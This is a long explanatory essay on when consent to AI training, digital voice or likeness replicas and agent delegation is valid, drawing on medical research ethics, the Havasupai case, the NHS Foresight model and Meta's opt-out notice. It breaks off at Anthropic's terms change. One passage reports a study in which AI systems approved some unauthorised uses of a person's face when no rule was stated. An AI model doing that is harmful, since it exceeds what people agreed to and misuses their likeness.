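# When consent to AI use of a person's data or likeness is meaningful

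## What consent does and what makes it valid

Consent is one person's agreement to let another do something that would otherwise wrong them. Patients give it before surgery, volunteers before joining a medical trial, and a homeowner by saying "come in" to a visitor. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now ask for consent to train models on people's writing and recordings, to use computer-generated versions of their faces and voices, and to let software act in their names. Most people answer with a signature or a click, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about when that justifies what the company does next.

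Suppose a voice actor records speech for a company and signs a form allowing it to build an AI copy of her voice to narrate audiobooks. The company would wrong her by using such a copy the day before she signs, but it seems that using one the day after would not wrong her. Although the recordings and software are the same, her signature has changed what the company may do with them and what she can fairly complain about.

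Consent turns a trespass into a dinner party and the commercial taking of someone's name and likeness into a biography, as the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd observed in *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?* (2005). A guest and a trespasser may stand in the same kitchen, and the only difference between them is the owner's permission. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, defines valid consent as consent that successfully releases someone from a duty. Valid consent therefore makes permissible what would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. If a person's agreement doesn't release the duty, the duty remains, regardless of the paperwork.

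Even valid consent permits only a certain set of uses, called its scope. A dinner invitation doesn't permit a guest to go upstairs and read the owner's letters. American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, follows the same principle. CALI's *Defenses Against the Intentional Torts*, a textbook chapter, notes that liability may arise when an entry or a contact exceeds what the person agreed to. The voice actor agreed to audiobooks. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) uses a similar case to point out that the same model could produce her voice delivering hate speech, endorsing a candidate or giving financial advice. Consent also applies only to the person who gives it. According to the legal philosopher Michelle Dempsey, valid consent means that the act no longer wrongs that person, which leaves open whether it wrongs anyone else.

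### The conditions

Medicine has the most developed account of when agreement works, known as informed consent. Writers in the field usually list five elements: the person must be competent, be told what is proposed, understand it, decide voluntarily and give consent. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their 1986 book on the history and theory of informed consent, Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp say they think scholars agree on these elements more than on almost anything else in the subject, but they don't accept the list as a definition. For example, a surgeon who needs an operation she has performed a thousand times can give well-informed consent even if nobody tells her anything about it.

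Competence is the ability to perform a particular task at a particular time, so an adult may be able to agree to a simple procedure but unable to weigh a complicated one. A US presidential commission proposed a sliding scale, on which the ability required rises with the stakes. By the same reasoning, someone signing away their voice for twenty years would need greater competence than someone letting an app store a single recording.

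The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes three legal standards for how much to disclose: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, and what the particular patient would find relevant given her own values. These standards can require different disclosures to the voice actor. A reasonable actor would want to know the fee and the length of the licence. This actor might also care, for religious reasons, whether the copy can narrate erotica, and only the third standard requires the company to find out about that concern.

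Philosophers disagree about whether the person must also understand what she is told. Faden and Beauchamp say she must, because nobody can autonomously authorise what they do not understand, though she may learn it from any source. Others require both disclosure and understanding because they see consent as a form of communication, which requires something of both parties. A third group requires full disclosure but very little understanding. Millum and Bromwich (2018) take this view in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*. According to Dougherty, they hold that a person need only understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what the other party is asking her to agree to. Patients and research volunteers often misunderstand basic facts that doctors have disclosed to them, so if valid consent requires understanding, much ordinary medical consent is defective.

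The undemanding view has some merit. Suppose the company gives the voice actor a short, clear summary and a week to read it, and she never opens the envelope. It seems harsh to say that the company has no permission because she was careless. But the view is hard to reconcile with a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a doctor gives an excellent explanation, then notices that the patient has misunderstood a crucial risk. The doctor ought to make some effort to explain again. A company that can see from its own records that hardly anyone opens its terms is in a similar position, and has less excuse because it wrote the terms.

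Dougherty offers a way to combine these thoughts. Whoever receives consent has duties to put the other person in a good enough position to decide, and cannot appeal to her agreement if she gave it because those duties were breached. In his example, a physician does not tell a man that removing his prostate will make him sterile. The man signs, but would never have accepted sterility, so the physician cannot use the signature as a defence. Dougherty adds that a person can be in too poor a position to consent even when the other side has done all it could, so the company's blameless conduct would not guarantee valid consent.

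The same principle applies to voluntariness, which requires that the agreement not result from coercion or manipulation. In one of Dougherty's cases, an officer threatens a wrongly arrested protester with prison unless she joins a research study. In another, a physician's sedative makes a patient careless about risk, and the patient then agrees to an operation. Neither consent is valid. Many people would also call agreement involuntary when someone has no tolerable alternative, but this is more contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a very sick, rich patient who must take an unpleasant drug or die. It would be absurd to conclude that nobody may give her the drug, so a lack of options cannot by itself void consent. It must also matter who removed the options and whether the offer itself makes refusal harmful, most obviously when the person asking for consent also controls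 the other person's job.

Faden and Beauchamp distinguish the last element, authorisation, from merely going along with a plan. A patient who submits to a doctor's order, as a child submits to a headmaster's punishment, has yielded without giving permission. A person who authorises a plan uses their own authority to give someone else the right to act, takes on some responsibility for what follows, and knows they are doing both. Many clicks on "I agree" look more like yielding, because the person just wants the box to go away.

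### Two senses of informed consent

Faden and Beauchamp argue that "informed consent" has two meanings. In the first, it is an autonomous authorisation, which means that a person intentionally authorises a plan with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others. They require only substantial understanding and freedom because they reject the idea that real informed consent is an unreachable ideal. In the second, which they call "effective" consent, it is whatever satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on the right form from a person of the right age. Usually one event is both, but either can occur without the other.

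Their example of authorisation without legal effect is Carol, who is nineteen. Her identical twin, Martie, has only one kidney and desperately needs a transplant after a car accident. Carol has expected this for years, and she agrees to give a kidney after talking it through with the transplant team and with friends. Her parents are furious that nobody consulted them. They decide to sue the surgeons and the hospital, because in their state nobody under twenty-one can consent to surgery. Carol fully authorised the operation, but she had not legally consented to it.

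For the reverse case, they cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form could count as valid consent even if the patient had understood nothing. The later amended version, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Informed consent to health care treatment or procedure*, keeps the main idea. A claim for lack of informed consent fails if the provider followed the standards of the profession and a reasonable person would have gained a general understanding from the information. It also fails if a reasonable person, properly advised, would have undergone the treatment anyway. A court presumes that a signed consent meeting these standards is valid, and a patient can rebut the presumption only by proving fraud, deception or misrepresentation of a material fact, not merely by showing that they didn't understand.

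A patient who signs in complete confusion has therefore given nominal consent, which meets a formal or legal requirement but not the conditions of valid consent. Under the statute, this consent is "valid", a usage that Faden and Beauchamp call misleading. Hospitals, courts and companies may rely on nominal consent without intending to deceive anyone, because they need something they can check and cannot verify a patient's comprehension from records. Problems arise when people treat the record of consent as valid consent itself.

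In a Massachusetts case of 1891, a woman joined a line of newly arrived immigrants receiving smallpox vaccinations and held out her arm, not realising that she was about to be injected. The doctor vaccinated her. Hurd would excuse him because he had no reasonable basis for thinking that the woman objected. But Hurd would not call the vaccination justified, because the woman never chose it and the doctor did violate her rights. An honest mistake about consent removes blame but does not create permission. A company that relies in good faith on the signature of someone who was misinformed could claim the same excuse, but a company that designs its sign-up page so that people will not notice what they are accepting could not.

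The reasons for requiring robust consent in medicine can also apply to deals over data and voices, even though Faden and Beauchamp confine the term "informed consent" to medicine and research, and ordinary commerce manages without full disclosure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the case for robust consent within medicine grows with the risk and impact of the intervention, with how far it touches private and value-laden matters, and with how conflicted and unsupervised the practitioner is. Several of these factors are strong in a long licence over someone's voice drafted by the company that profits from it, while nearly all are weak when a spelling checker learns from a corrected typo.

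### Three things that companies ask for

Training data are the text, images, sound or records from which an AI model learns. Consent to training is unusually hard to undo. Learning from the actor's recordings adjusts the numbers inside the model, where their effects are mixed with those of everything else it learned from, so the model holds no separate file of them that someone could delete. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of methods for removing information from large language models, states that retraining from scratch removes unwanted data but is computationally infeasible in most cases. Developers can aim lower, for instance at a model that no longer reveals the content when a tester asks for it. *Position* (2026), a paper on loose uses of the term "machine unlearning", argues that this is a different guarantee and needs a different name. The difference matters for withdrawal, meaning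 the ending of a permission already given and the effect this has on what was done under it. A person who withdraws from training can expect a company to leave her data out of the next model, but she may not be able to have its effects removed from the current one.

A persona licence is a contract that lets someone else make and use a digital replica, a computer-generated voice or likeness recognisable as a particular real person. A person's speech may help train a model without any listener noticing, but a replica speaks in public as that person. If it sells a fraudulent investment, listeners will connect the fraud with that person, so it matters a great deal which uses the licence covers. *Consent as Continuing Governance* (Ren, 2026) identifies the characteristic failure as treating permission for one use as permission for another, and tests whether AI systems can tell the difference.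 In 1,014 runs across five widely used AI systems, a fictional company asked to use a picture of the researcher's own face. When the prompt stated that a valid authorisation must cover the purpose, the systems allowed none of 540 unauthorised requests. When the prompt stated no rule and simply asked for advertising material, with the licence record attached, they went along with 12 of 75.

In Ren's pilot, when no licence existed, a record stating the picture's origin raised approvals from 0 of 29 to 5 of 30, and to 8 of 30 when the record also named the company as the file's copyright holder. All thirteen approvals concerned an AI-generated portrait, apparently on the mistaken view that a face drawn by a machine belongs to no one. The pilot had only one subject, so it shows that this confusion happens but not how common it is.

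An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or buying things, on a user's behalf. Letting it do so is delegation, which means giving another party authority to act in one's name, within limits and until one revokes it. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines a user's right to let an agent operate her accounts as revocable and limited in scope, and requires the agent to act as her representative, never as a new owner. Delegation complicates consent because an agent's actions unfold over time. Ordinarily, a person agrees to an action, someone performs it, and nothing further depends on the consent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), the report of a three-day workshop of thirty experts, describes how an agent breaks that sequence. A user asks an agent to book a restaurant. The agent gives her address to one restaurant,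 the booking fails, and it tries another, but the first restaurant keeps the address. If she changes her mind halfway through a longer task, a second agent further down the chain may carry on as though she hadn't. These scenarios come from a workshop and are not measurements, but they are plausible.

One product can involve all three. The voice actor's recordings may train a general speech model, her licence may cover a replica, and an agent may one day use that replica to answer her phone. A single signature at the start would be poor evidence of which of these uses she had agreed to.

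### Five questions to ask of any agreement

The conditions of valid consent, together with these differences, yield five plain questions.

1. Did the person understand what they were agreeing to?
2. Could they refuse at a tolerable cost?
3. Was the use kept within what they agreed to?
4. Could they stop it?
5. Did it bind or harm people who never agreed?

If the voice actor did not understand what she agreed to, or could not afford to refuse, her consent is in doubt, and so is everything done under it. If the company uses her voice for more than audiobooks, her consent may have been valid, but it does not cover the new use. These problems need different remedies. Better explanations would not help an actor who understood her contract but whose licensee ignored it.

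People can lose a lot by refusing, even when nobody threatens them. In *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, an essay for the research institute Data & Society, Kane (2026) points out that someone who gives up a smartphone to protect her data may also lose touch with her community. Kane regards that as a false choice. The rich patient's case suggests that the prospect of a serious loss does not always void consent, but it does make the click weak evidence that the person wanted what she accepted.

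Whether consent must be revocable depends on the kind of agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a car seller, who cannot withdraw consent after signing, with a patient, who can normally withdraw consent to invasive treatment even after agreeing to it repeatedly. This suggests that medical consent is meant to give the patient continuing control. A persona licence has features of both. It is a commercial contract on which the buyer may have spent money, but it concerns something that remains part of the seller, her voice.

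Even a personal project can use data about people who never agreed to it. *Who are you?* (2026), a study that built AI imitations of people from their message archives, warns that such archives can hold a relative's address or a friend's sexual history. The person who hands over the archive can consent only for herself.

### Better decisions and forbidden bargains

Two sorts of safeguard respond to these problems, and they need different defences. The first sort, which includes plain summaries, comprehension tests, independent advice and waiting periods, leaves the choice with the person and is meant to improve it. According to Faden and Beauchamp, one set of such rules is better than another, other things being equal, if it produces more autonomous authorisations, turns away fewer people who have truly authorised the plan, and lets through fewer who have not. In Carol's case, a rule turned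 away real consent, while in the case of the confused patient in North Carolina, a rule let through someone who had not truly consented. Tightening a rule to catch more confused patients will often turn away more people like Carol. Faden and Beauchamp add that policy-makers must also weigh the burden on the institutions that have to follow the rule.

The other sort of safeguard limits what anyone may agree to at all. Nobody can validly sell themselves into slavery, however informed and willing they are, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the same may hold for joining a clinical trial one can never leave. A legal ban on perpetual, irrevocable voice licences would be a safeguard of this sort. Faden and Beauchamp's ranking cannot justify such a ban, because by that ranking the ban errs whenever it stops a competent actor who understands the licence and wants it anyway.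 Its defenders need a different argument. They might say that nobody should hold arbitrary power over another person, even by invitation, or that an actor needs protection at forty from a choice she made at twenty-two. Those who put autonomy first can reply that a person who may not make a binding bargain loses a freedom and perhaps some income, since buyers will pay less for a licence that can end. Better disclosure will not settle this disagreement, because it remains even if the actor fully understood the licence.

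## Medical research: disclosure and tested understanding

Medical researchers have worked for decades to make sure that volunteers understand what they are agreeing to, and have measured how well this works. They have particular reason to worry about it because a doctor who enrols a patient in a clinical trial has a second aim besides the usual one of helping that patient. She also wants an answer that may help only other people, and the patient takes on some risk for it.

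### What researchers must do

The modern rules go back to 1947, when American judges at Nuremberg convicted Nazi physicians of experimenting on prisoners. Their judgment listed ten principles for research on human beings, which became known as the Nuremberg Code. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* summarises the first as requiring people to consent freely, without coercion, fraud or deception, and to understand enough about the study's nature, length, purpose and risks.

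The United States wrote its own principles after the Tuskegee scandal, in which government doctors had watched syphilis progress in hundreds of Black men for forty years without treating it. The Belmont Report, published by a national commission in 1979, divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. The commission made researchers responsible for checking whether volunteers understood, and suggested spoken or written tests when the risks were serious.

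American researchers must explain a study's purpose, length and procedures, its foreseeable risks and benefits, the alternatives to joining, and how far the records will stay confidential. They must also say that people may refuse or leave without penalty. *Assessing the Usability of a Novel Toolkit for Creating Visual Key Information* explains that since 2018 the consent form has had to include a "concise and focused summary" of what matters most to the decision. *Decentralized Clinical Trials* quotes the European Union's regulation on drug trials, which defines consent as willingness to join "a specific clinical trial".

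An independent ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) must approve the study before recruitment starts. Its members review the consent form and the protocol, which sets out what the researchers will do, to whom and why. They can waive consent in narrow circumstances, such as emergencies or studies with minimal risk. Participants can withdraw at any time, but under the EU regulation researchers may keep using data gathered before they left.

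The consent forms for late-stage Covid-19 vaccine trials averaged more than 8,000 words. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) blame the length of consent forms partly on sponsors and committees preoccupied with legal protection. They also point out that committees see the form but not the conversation that goes with it.

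### How much participants understand

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies that asked trial participants, or the parents of child participants, what they understood.

| What the participant needed to grasp | Share who did (Tam and colleagues) |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
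| They were taking part in research | 74.7% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| The potential benefits | 74.0% |
| The study's purpose | 69.6% |
| The potential risks and side-effects | 67.0% |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% |
| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% |
| The study compared treatments | 62.9% |
| The treatment might not work | 62.4% |
| At least one risk, by name | 54.9% |
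| Placebo | 53.3% |
| Randomisation | 52.1% |

Nearly half of participants did not understand randomisation, in which chance decides which treatment each person gets. Nearly half also did not understand placebos, the dummy treatments that researchers use for comparison. A quarter did not know that they could leave the trial, so the right to withdraw was of little use to them.

Critically ill participants were less likely than others to understand the nature of the study or to name a risk. Participants in low-income countries were less likely to understand that taking part was voluntary, and Tam and colleagues suggest that some may feel unable to refuse because they fear their doctor's disapproval. If so, a patient who says she had no choice may be describing her situation more accurately than the consent form does.

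Some of the apparent confusion is forgetting. In the largest of the studies, interviewers questioned 1,789 people about a cholesterol trial about five years after it ended. Multiple-choice tests, by contrast, probably overstate understanding. Participants who had to answer in their own words did worse on the study's purpose, on voluntariness and on the freedom to withdraw than those who picked from a list.

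Tam and colleagues found no improvement in any component over thirty years. They offer several explanations, including that trials have become more complicated and that their analysis was too weak to detect a rise. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials*, updated the analysis with 117 studies and put understanding of randomisation at only 39.4%. They also put understanding of placebos at 4.8%, with a margin of error under half a percentage point. The placebo figure deserves little weight, because studies of different trials in different countries rarely agree so closely and because it is so far from the earlier 53.3%.

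Evidence for the tests of participants' understanding is also limited. Faisal, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials*, reviewed 148 studies and found only three measures with good evidence that they are valid and reliable. The most commonly used questionnaire was not one of them. We can safely conclude that many participants misunderstand basic features of their trials, but the reported percentages are rough.

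### What raises understanding

*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviews randomised trials of 54 ways to help people understand the research they are asked to join. On average, improved forms raised understanding scores by 1.73 standard deviations and longer discussions raised them by 0.53. Videos and computer presentations raised them by 0.30, which could have been chance.

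The result for forms would be very large if it held up, but the individual trials are less impressive. Only nine of the 22 changes to forms produced a significant gain, and in eight of those the readers were considering a hypothetical study. The ninth involved a real study, but it required new mothers to opt out instead of opting in and did not simplify anything.

A much larger test in a real HIV trial found no benefit from a shorter consent form. Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017), in *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, assigned some of the trial's sites to use a standard form and others a concise one. At the standard-form sites, 82.0% of participants answered the question about randomisation correctly, compared with 80.2% at the concise-form sites. The median score was 13 out of 16 in both groups. Both groups did far better than the participants in the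 pooled studies, perhaps because what staff told people at those sites mattered more than the form.

Emanuel and colleagues tested consent forms without staff to explain them. They asked 334 American adults to imagine joining a stroke-prevention study and gave each of them one of three forms to read online: the 21-page form a drug company had used, a 14-page plain-language rewrite with tables and timelines, or a three-page summary. Readers of the 14-page form got 79.3% of the questions right, compared with 65.7% for the original and 69.3% for the summary. On randomisation, the scores were 73.8%, 57.3% and 71.0% respectively. Plain writing does seem to help when people have only the form, although cutting it to three pages lost much of the overall benefit.

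The results also show that a person's own report of understanding is weak evidence that they understood. Of the people who read the original form, 93% felt well informed or very well informed, but only 31% could identify the drug's most common risk. A box marked "I have read and understood" records the same kind of self-report.

Video has not shown much benefit in real studies either. Gouda, Glover and colleagues (2026), in *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, gave 1,535 people an 11-page online form for a real study of obesity and heart disease. Three-quarters of them also got a video of about 13 minutes, presented by a physician, by an actor playing a patient, or through animation. About 58% joined, and 86% of those scored at least five out of seven on a short test. Neither figure differed significantly between the groups. Only people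 who joined took the test, so the trial cannot show whether a video helped anyone decide against joining.

Conversation has a better record, though the evidence is thin. In one trial that Nishimura and colleagues include, a telephone call from an oncology nurse raised cancer patients' scores from 66% to 83%. In another, elderly volunteers repeated a quiz up to three times if they got anything wrong, and scored 89% against 69%. In a similar method called teach-back, the researcher asks the volunteer to explain the study in her own words, corrects any mistakes, and asks again. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* cites a review of six studies with 1,620 participants, in which comprehension was highest in the two studies that used teach-back or a similar method. Software may be able to do some of this work. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* describes a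 randomised trial about coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, in which patients who could ask a chatbot questions understood the risks better than patients who had the usual talk with a physician.

Other tools give patients a more active role in the decision. *Interventions to support patient decision making about taking part in health research* (Hersch, O'Hara and colleagues, 2025) reviewed lists of questions to ask the researchers and worksheets for weighing reasons for and against joining. Of the ten controlled studies that measured knowledge, six found a significant gain and one a significant loss. The tools had little effect on how many people took part, which should reassure sponsors who fear that better-informed people will decline to join.

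### The Havasupai blood samples

A participant can fully understand a study and still not have agreed to what researchers do later. The Havasupai, a Native American tribe in the Grand Canyon, learned this from a project they had requested. In 1989, tribe members approached John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, because diabetes was increasing in their community. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, to look for a genetic cause.

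Accounts of the consent process conflict. According to *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* (AI/AN here means American Indian and Alaska Native), about 400 people gave blood between 1990 and 1994, and all signed a form that let the researchers "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* counts about 100 donors in 1990 and about 130 later. It quotes the same wording, but adds that the researchers sought no written informed consent and mentioned only diabetes. In both accounts, the donors believed they were giving blood for diabetes research.

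The researchers found no genetic link to diabetes and dropped that work in 1991 without telling the tribe the result. They and others then used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding, alcoholism and the tribe's migration. In 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, attended a dissertation presentation at the university and discovered that her own sample was being used.

Tribe members said they would never have agreed to research on mental illness, which carried a heavy stigma. The migration research traced their ancestors to Asia. The legal scholar Hank Greely explains in *The Ethics of Our Inquiry* that the Havasupai knew their people had been created in the canyon and had always lived there, and that researchers had used their DNA to support a different story.

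The university's ethics board had approved research on both diabetes and schizophrenia, according to *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans*. The donors said nobody had made the schizophrenia research clear to them. The tribe sued in 2004 and won a settlement in 2010 that included money and the return of the samples. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the form's wording covered the later studies.

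Researchers now distinguish three ways to set the scope of consent for stored samples and data. Under specific consent, each donor agrees to one study, and a scientist who later wants to use the blood for schizophrenia research must ask again. The safest reading of what the Havasupai agreed to is that they gave this kind of consent. Contacting donors again is expensive because some will have moved or died.

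Broad consent covers a described range of future research, usually with a committee to decide which projects fall inside it. It can be valid, since a person may reasonably trust an institution with choices she does not want to make one by one, but she has to know that she is doing so. The Havasupai donors signed a broad form, but they relied on a conversation that was about diabetes. Even an openly broad request can leave people unsure of what they have granted. In *Broad consent in the emergency department*, 95.1% of patients said that they understood. Yet when the researchers asked which parts of the consent they had given, between 9.8% and 16.4% of patients' responses, depending on the part, did not match the nurse's record, mostly because patients left the answer blank.

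Hersch and colleagues describe a web platform for dynamic consent, where people make separate choices about their genomic data step by step and can change them later. The system alerts the researchers when they do. With such an account, Tilousi could have allowed the diabetes work and refused the rest. She could not have stopped her neighbours from allowing a study of the whole tribe's origins, and whether a community should decide such things together is a separate question.

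American researchers can also legally avoid all three. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* explains that US regulators do not treat research on samples stripped of personal identifiers as research on human subjects, so the usual consent rules do not apply. But if the samples are still labelled with the group's name, a finding about schizophrenia or ancestry can harm its members just as much.

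### Foresight and the records of 57 million people

Removing names was also central to Foresight, an AI model that researchers at University College London and King's College London trained on records from England's National Health Service (NHS). Foresight learns to predict the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a chatbot's underlying model learns to predict the next word in a text. An earlier version drew on the records of two NHS trusts. In May 2025, NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a research centre involved in the work, announced a national version that used de-identified data on about 57 million people. The model and the data stayed in a secure computing environment that the NHS controls.

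Nobody had asked these people whether the records of their doctor's appointments, vaccinations and hospital visits could be used to train an AI model. ZME Science reported that the project left out people who had already declined to share the records held by their general practitioner (GP), but that this refusal did not cover hospital visits, vaccination records or national registries. Nobody could have a record removed from the model after training.

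According to the Dutch outlet ICT&health, the researchers relied on pandemic-era exceptions to data-protection policy, on the ground that Foresight served only research related to Covid-19. Family doctors are legally responsible for their patients' records, but David Wrigley of the British Medical Association told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that doctors had not known of this use of data collected for Covid-19 research. In June 2025 the Royal College of General Practitioners (2025) backed a call for a pause and for NHS England, the body that runs the health service, to refer itself to the data-protection regulator. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it, and its *Foresight AI case study*, an undated web page, lists the project as "currently paused".

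The project's defenders have a serious case. Nobody can talk individually with 57 million people, and a model that included only the willing might predict badly for everyone else. Research ethics already allows committees to waive consent when the risk is minimal. But it is disputed whether the risk was minimal here. Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at Oxford, told New Scientist that the richness that makes such data valuable for AI also makes it very hard to anonymise. Someone must also grant a waiver on the record. The campaign group medConfidential (2025) complained to the regulator that NHS England could not produce information showing that it had met its own decision-making obligations. The group found one line in a 2020 register of data uses, written three years before the project began.

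Clearer consent forms would not have helped Foresight's patients, because they were given no form. They also cannot get their records back, as the Havasupai got back their samples. Greely recounts that after parents sued, Texas had to incinerate some five million blood spots it had taken from newborns and kept for research, but nobody can pick one patient's record out of a trained model and destroy it.

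### How much understanding validity requires

If half of participants misunderstand randomisation, it matters whether their consent was valid anyway. Suppose a man with high blood pressure joins a trial of two drugs. A nurse tells him that a computer will choose his drug at random, which is also written on the form. He nods and signs, but believes his doctor will pick whichever drug suits him best.

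By Faden and Beauchamp's standard of substantial understanding, he has probably not authorised what happens to him. He thinks he is accepting personal care, but his treatment is assigned at random. This standard gives weight to how the choice looked to him. But it also implies that many of the trials behind modern medicines wronged people who would have signed up just as happily had they understood.

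Millum and Bromwich avoid that result because they require so little understanding. They still want researchers to disclose a lot, because withholding relevant facts gives a person illegitimate control over someone else's decision. The man in the trial clearly knows that he is consenting and how to refuse. Whether he knows what the researchers are asking him to permit depends on how one describes the request. He understands the nurse if she is asking him to take one of two drugs and come in for check-ups, but not if she is asking him to let a computer choose the drug. The computer's choice is a large part of what separates this trial from ordinary treatment.

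Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer, in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011), argue that consent is a transaction and must be fair to both sides. A researcher who has treated the man fairly, and who reasonably takes his signature as consent, may go ahead even if his decision was not fully autonomous. One might object, as Hurd did about the immigrant whom a doctor vaccinated by mistake, that an honest error excuses the researcher without creating a permission. Miller and Wertheimer can reply that people need rules for giving permission that the other side can follow, and that nobody could run a trial if hidden confusion invalidated signatures. That seems right, but what researchers can reasonably take as consent depends on what they know, and after decades of studies like those Tam and colleagues pooled, a nod is weak evidence that someone has understood randomisation.

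In *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003), Onora O'Neill doubts that consent procedures can secure autonomy. She thinks they matter because they give people reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced them. She also thinks patients should be able to control how much information they receive and to withdraw their consent. The nurse told the truth and the man was free to ask more or to leave, so O'Neill would have little to object to here. She would object much more if the nurse had talked about finding the right drug for him.

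Most of this disagreement arises only if nobody checks what the participant understands. Suppose the nurse asks the man, "Who will choose your drug?" and he answers, "My doctor." If she enrols him without correcting him, he still lacks substantial understanding and the transaction no longer looks fair. She is also exploiting a false belief that she could have corrected in one sentence, which is close to deceiving him. Ignorance is a poor excuse for a researcher who avoids asking so that she won't find out. Correcting people may take some tact. In *Trial participants' self-reported understanding of randomisation phrases in participation information leaflets*, Shiely, Murphy and colleagues (2024) found that participants disliked explanations that compared randomisation with gambling or luck.

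Someone who still gets it wrong at the third attempt poses a harder problem. A strict pass mark would keep him out of a trial that might help him, and it would disproportionately exclude people with little schooling, who score lower on these tests. It seems better to admit him to a low-risk study but not to a dangerous one. The sliding scale that some propose for competence is a sensible model here, with the required level of understanding rising with the risk.

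### What AI developers can copy

An AI company could easily copy the comprehension check. Before it buys the right to replicate an actor's voice, it could ask her who may use the replica and for how long, and correct her if she is wrong. Plain writing made a real difference for the volunteers Emanuel and colleagues recruited, who, like people reading terms on a screen, had no nurse beside them. But those volunteers knew a test was coming, and most said they had read carefully. Few people read an app's terms that way, so testing their understanding is more useful than rewriting the terms.

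Companies could also submit their plans to an outside committee before they collect anything. The committee would need to know what people had actually heard, because the board at Arizona State approved schizophrenia research that the donors knew nothing about.

The protocol is much harder to copy. A trial researcher can ask participants "what is this study for?" and mark their answers because the protocol fixes the study's purpose, and she has to go back to the committee to change it. A company that trains a general-purpose model can't specify the correct answer, because its customers will find uses that nobody there has thought of. It can use a phrase such as "to improve our services", but that rules out about as little as "behavioral/medical disorders" did.

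Broad consent is the closest fit, and it depends on someone having the authority to refuse later uses. Biobanks, which store samples for future research, have committees that can do this. A developer that asks for broad consent without a comparable body is asking people to trust its own judgement about uses it profits from. Dynamic consent suits a digital replica better than training data, because the company can stop one use of a voice without stopping the others.

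## Platform users whose posts and chats train AI models

Many technology companies announce that they will train AI on people's posts or conversations, offer a way to refuse, and include everyone who doesn't use it. This is an opt-out system. Under an opt-in system, a company uses data only from people who say yes. Medical trials are opt-in, so a researcher has to leave out any patient who doesn't reply. Two notices from 2025, one from Meta and one from Anthropic, show what the choice looked like to users.

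### Meta's notice to Europeans

In April 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* that it would train its AI models on public posts and comments by adults in the European Union, and on what people typed to its chatbot, Meta AI. Training would start on 27 May.

Users learned of this through an in-app notification or an email. According to Tuta, which published instructions for objecting, the email's subject line was "Learn how we'll use your information as we improve AI at Meta". The subject line didn't indicate that users had a decision to make. To refuse, they had to follow a link marked "Object" under the heading "What you can do".

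The link led to a form, which one user copied and published. On it, Meta told people they had "the right to object" and required an email address but made giving reasons optional. The same user received a confirmation within minutes (Meta, 2025). PPC Land (2025), a marketing news site, quotes one person who "got rejected" and another who complained of a broken link. Two complaints on social media don't show how often the form failed.

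The Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) explains that Meta planned to train AI on everything public on a user's profile, including old posts, photos, videos and captions, unless the user acted to prevent it. Someone who shared holiday pictures in 2010 and now rarely logs in would have to notice Meta's email to keep them out. She could also change her old posts from public to private, a control that the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* lists among the improvements Meta made after the regulator's review.

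An objection covered less than many people would expect. It applied only to future training, so objecting in July did not undo training that Meta had done in June. It covered only the account the user objected from and any accounts linked to it. Even if a person had objected or had never had an account, Meta could use a photo of them that a friend had posted publicly, or a caption that mentioned them. The Hamburg regulator advised asking the friend to object or to delete the picture. Keeping out information that Meta had collected from the wider web or licensed from other companies required a different form, which asked for supporting documents.

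A user who read both the Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner's advice and Meta's objection form would not have known whether they could object to the use of their chatbot conversations. The commissioner told users that they could not, but Meta stated on the form that an objection covered those conversations too.

In March 2026 Meta updated its announcement to clarify that it does not train on private messages with friends and family unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI features. One member of a group can therefore make everyone else's messages available for training, but Meta's objection form deals with one person at a time. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI assistants in encrypted messaging services be off until people opt in, and names group consent as an issue services need to work out.

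### Anthropic's change to its consumer terms

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, promised in an earlier version of its *Privacy Policy* not to train models on users' chats, with a few exceptions. The company changed this in August 2025. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out.

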